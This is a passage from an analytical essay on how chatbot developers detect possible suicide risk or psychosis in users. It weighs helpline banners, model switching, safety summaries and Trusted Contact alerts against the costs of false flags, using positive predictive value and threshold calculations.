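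For *mentioning support*, the chance of illness begins to matter, and so does the wording. Anthropic keeps C low by using a banner that the user can dismiss. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, a detection system separate from Claude shows the banner when a conversation touches on distress, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The banner lists helplines and a tool for making a safety plan, has no consequences for the user's account, and does not reappear for about two hours. Anthropic says the system also flags fictional scenarios about suicide, so a novelist may see the banner while writing.

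Anthropic writes that it would "rather offer support when it's not needed" than miss someone who could use it. In terms of the formula, it has judged C to be very small and chosen a low threshold. That threshold is reasonable for a banner that makes no claim about the user, but it would be much harder to defend if Claude told people that their writing suggested a mental disorder. The benefit is also uncertain, because users can easily ignore such messages, as Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* points out.

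*Switching models.* OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* described a plan to move sensitive conversations from whichever model the user had chosen to a reasoning model, which takes longer to work through a reply. By October 2025, the company was instead sending many of these conversations to GPT-5 Instant because it responds faster, according to its *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025). A wrongly flagged user loses little if the second model is about as good as the first. If the second model is plainly better, a company could give it to everyone and avoid relying on flags.

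*Keeping a note.* OpenAI began describing "safety summaries" in May 2026. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) defines them as short, factual notes about earlier conversations that may matter in rare, high-risk situations. A specially trained model writes them. OpenAI says it keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns, currently suicide, self-harm and harm to others. That list does not include disorganised writing or psychosis.

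The summaries seem to help with the dangers they cover. In OpenAI's tests of risk that emerged across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 percent for harm to others. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries. But OpenAI does not report the starting rates or the share of summaries that concerned people who were not at risk, so readers cannot calculate a PPV from these results.

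The summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy across more than 4,000 evaluations. That average could mean that most summaries had a trivial flaw, or that about five in six were perfect and the rest scored 1. The second would be much worse for a user whose record was wrong.

Correcting such a record may be difficult. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes how users can edit or delete what the chatbot remembers about them, but turning memory off does not stop "limited safety and security uses of context". OpenAI may use such context even in temporary chats, which do not create or update memories. A user planning violence should not be able to erase the warning signs, but that reason is weaker when the record only notes that someone once wrote three confusing paragraphs.

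A note can also make later evidence less independent. If the chatbot reads March's note, "possibly disorganised", before it reads April's messages, it may judge them more harshly, and an April flag would then partly repeat the March one. A safer note would record what happened, such as "could not follow two messages; user said they had pasted the wrong file". Better still, the developer could score the new messages without showing the detector the note.

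For adult users, OpenAI alerts another person only about self-harm, and only if the user has set this up. According to *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), the user names another adult, who must accept within a week. If software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case, aiming to do so within an hour. If they agree that there is a serious concern, the contact receives a brief message saying that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way, with no transcript or details of the chat.

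Each step lowers C or raises p. The user has consented, is told first that an alert may be sent, and can remove the contact at any time. Human review adds a second test, but not an independent one, because the reviewers see a conversation that software has already marked as alarming. OpenAI acknowledges that a notification may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing.

Such safeguards also limit who benefits. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) found that a new user could create an account without seeing any mention of the feature. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no numbers. The psychologist Jennifer Lockman pointed out that people who are seriously thinking about suicide often believe they are a burden, which may make them reluctant to name anyone. People becoming psychotic might also be reluctant if they have started to distrust their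 family.

Disorganised writing alone could hardly justify an alert. If an alert helps an unwell user twice as much as it harms a well one, it is justified only when the chance of illness is above one in three. That is about 30 times the chance after one flag at 95 percent specificity. Calling the police would require a higher chance still. TechIssuesToday reports that OpenAI may tell the police about imminent threats of serious harm to others, but was not referring cases of self-harm, partly because those conversations are so private.

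### Problems with the calculation

The rule works only if B and C are measured in the same unit. Months of untreated psychosis, a loss of privacy and a patronising reply have no obvious common unit. The total can also depend on whether small harms add up. If a question takes each of the 49,965 wrongly flagged users ten seconds, they lose about 139 hours in total. Most people would accept that loss to help even one seriously ill person, and many would say that no number of ten-second delays could outweigh a death.

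Raising C slightly would not address objections about consent. Someone who thinks a company has no right to assess their mental health without asking will not think a larger benefit to somebody else justifies the assessment. A developer could try to represent this view with a very large C, but would be choosing the number to fit the conclusion.

People also weigh the same outcomes differently. Djulbegovic and colleagues' formula includes a weight for how much the decision-maker cares about harm compared with benefit, and doubling that weight doubles the threshold. In medicine the patient often decides, but with a chatbot the company usually does, and it may face a lawsuit over a missed inference but rarely suffers much from a false one. Letting users choose their own settings would make the threshold reflect their values, at least for those who find the settings.

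One alternative is to act without estimating p. Teismann and colleagues describe a precautionary principle, under which a plausible and serious threat justifies a response even if nobody can quantify it. They apply it to suicidal thoughts and behaviour that are already present. A muddled message, by contrast, is alarming only because of what might have caused it. Without some estimate of how likely that cause is, the principle would apply to all 50,000 flagged users.

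Some false flags may do less harm than the calculation assumes, or even some good. Haghish, Laeng and Czajkowski (2023), in *Are false positives in suicide classification models a risk group?*, argue that people whom a suicide model wrongly flags may still be at raised risk, which makes the flag a "true alarm". Similarly, a chatbot might wrongly suspect psychosis in someone who is grieving, exhausted or physically ill and would welcome a kind question. This supports asking how someone is, but not naming psychosis. The argument also doesn't apply to people whom the detector flags because of how they normally speak.

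For those people, C probably grows with repetition, because being asked "Are you all right?" for the thirtieth time is worse than being asked once. If false flags fell at random on 5 percent of well users each week, about 93 percent of all well users would receive at least one in a year, and most would soon forget it. If the errors followed people's usual style, the same 5 percent could receive one every week, though the total number of false flags would be the same.

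The average can also hide differences between groups. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 4 percent of 900,000 users who write standard English and 14 percent of 100,000 who write another variety. The overall rate is still 5 percent, but the second group, a tenth of the users, receives 28 percent of the false flags. If illness is equally common in both groups and the detector finds it equally well, B must be about 71 times C to justify acting on a flag in the first group and about 250 times C in the second. A developer who judged B to be 100 times C would conclude from the overall figure of 89 that acting was justified, but in the second group it would do more harm than good.
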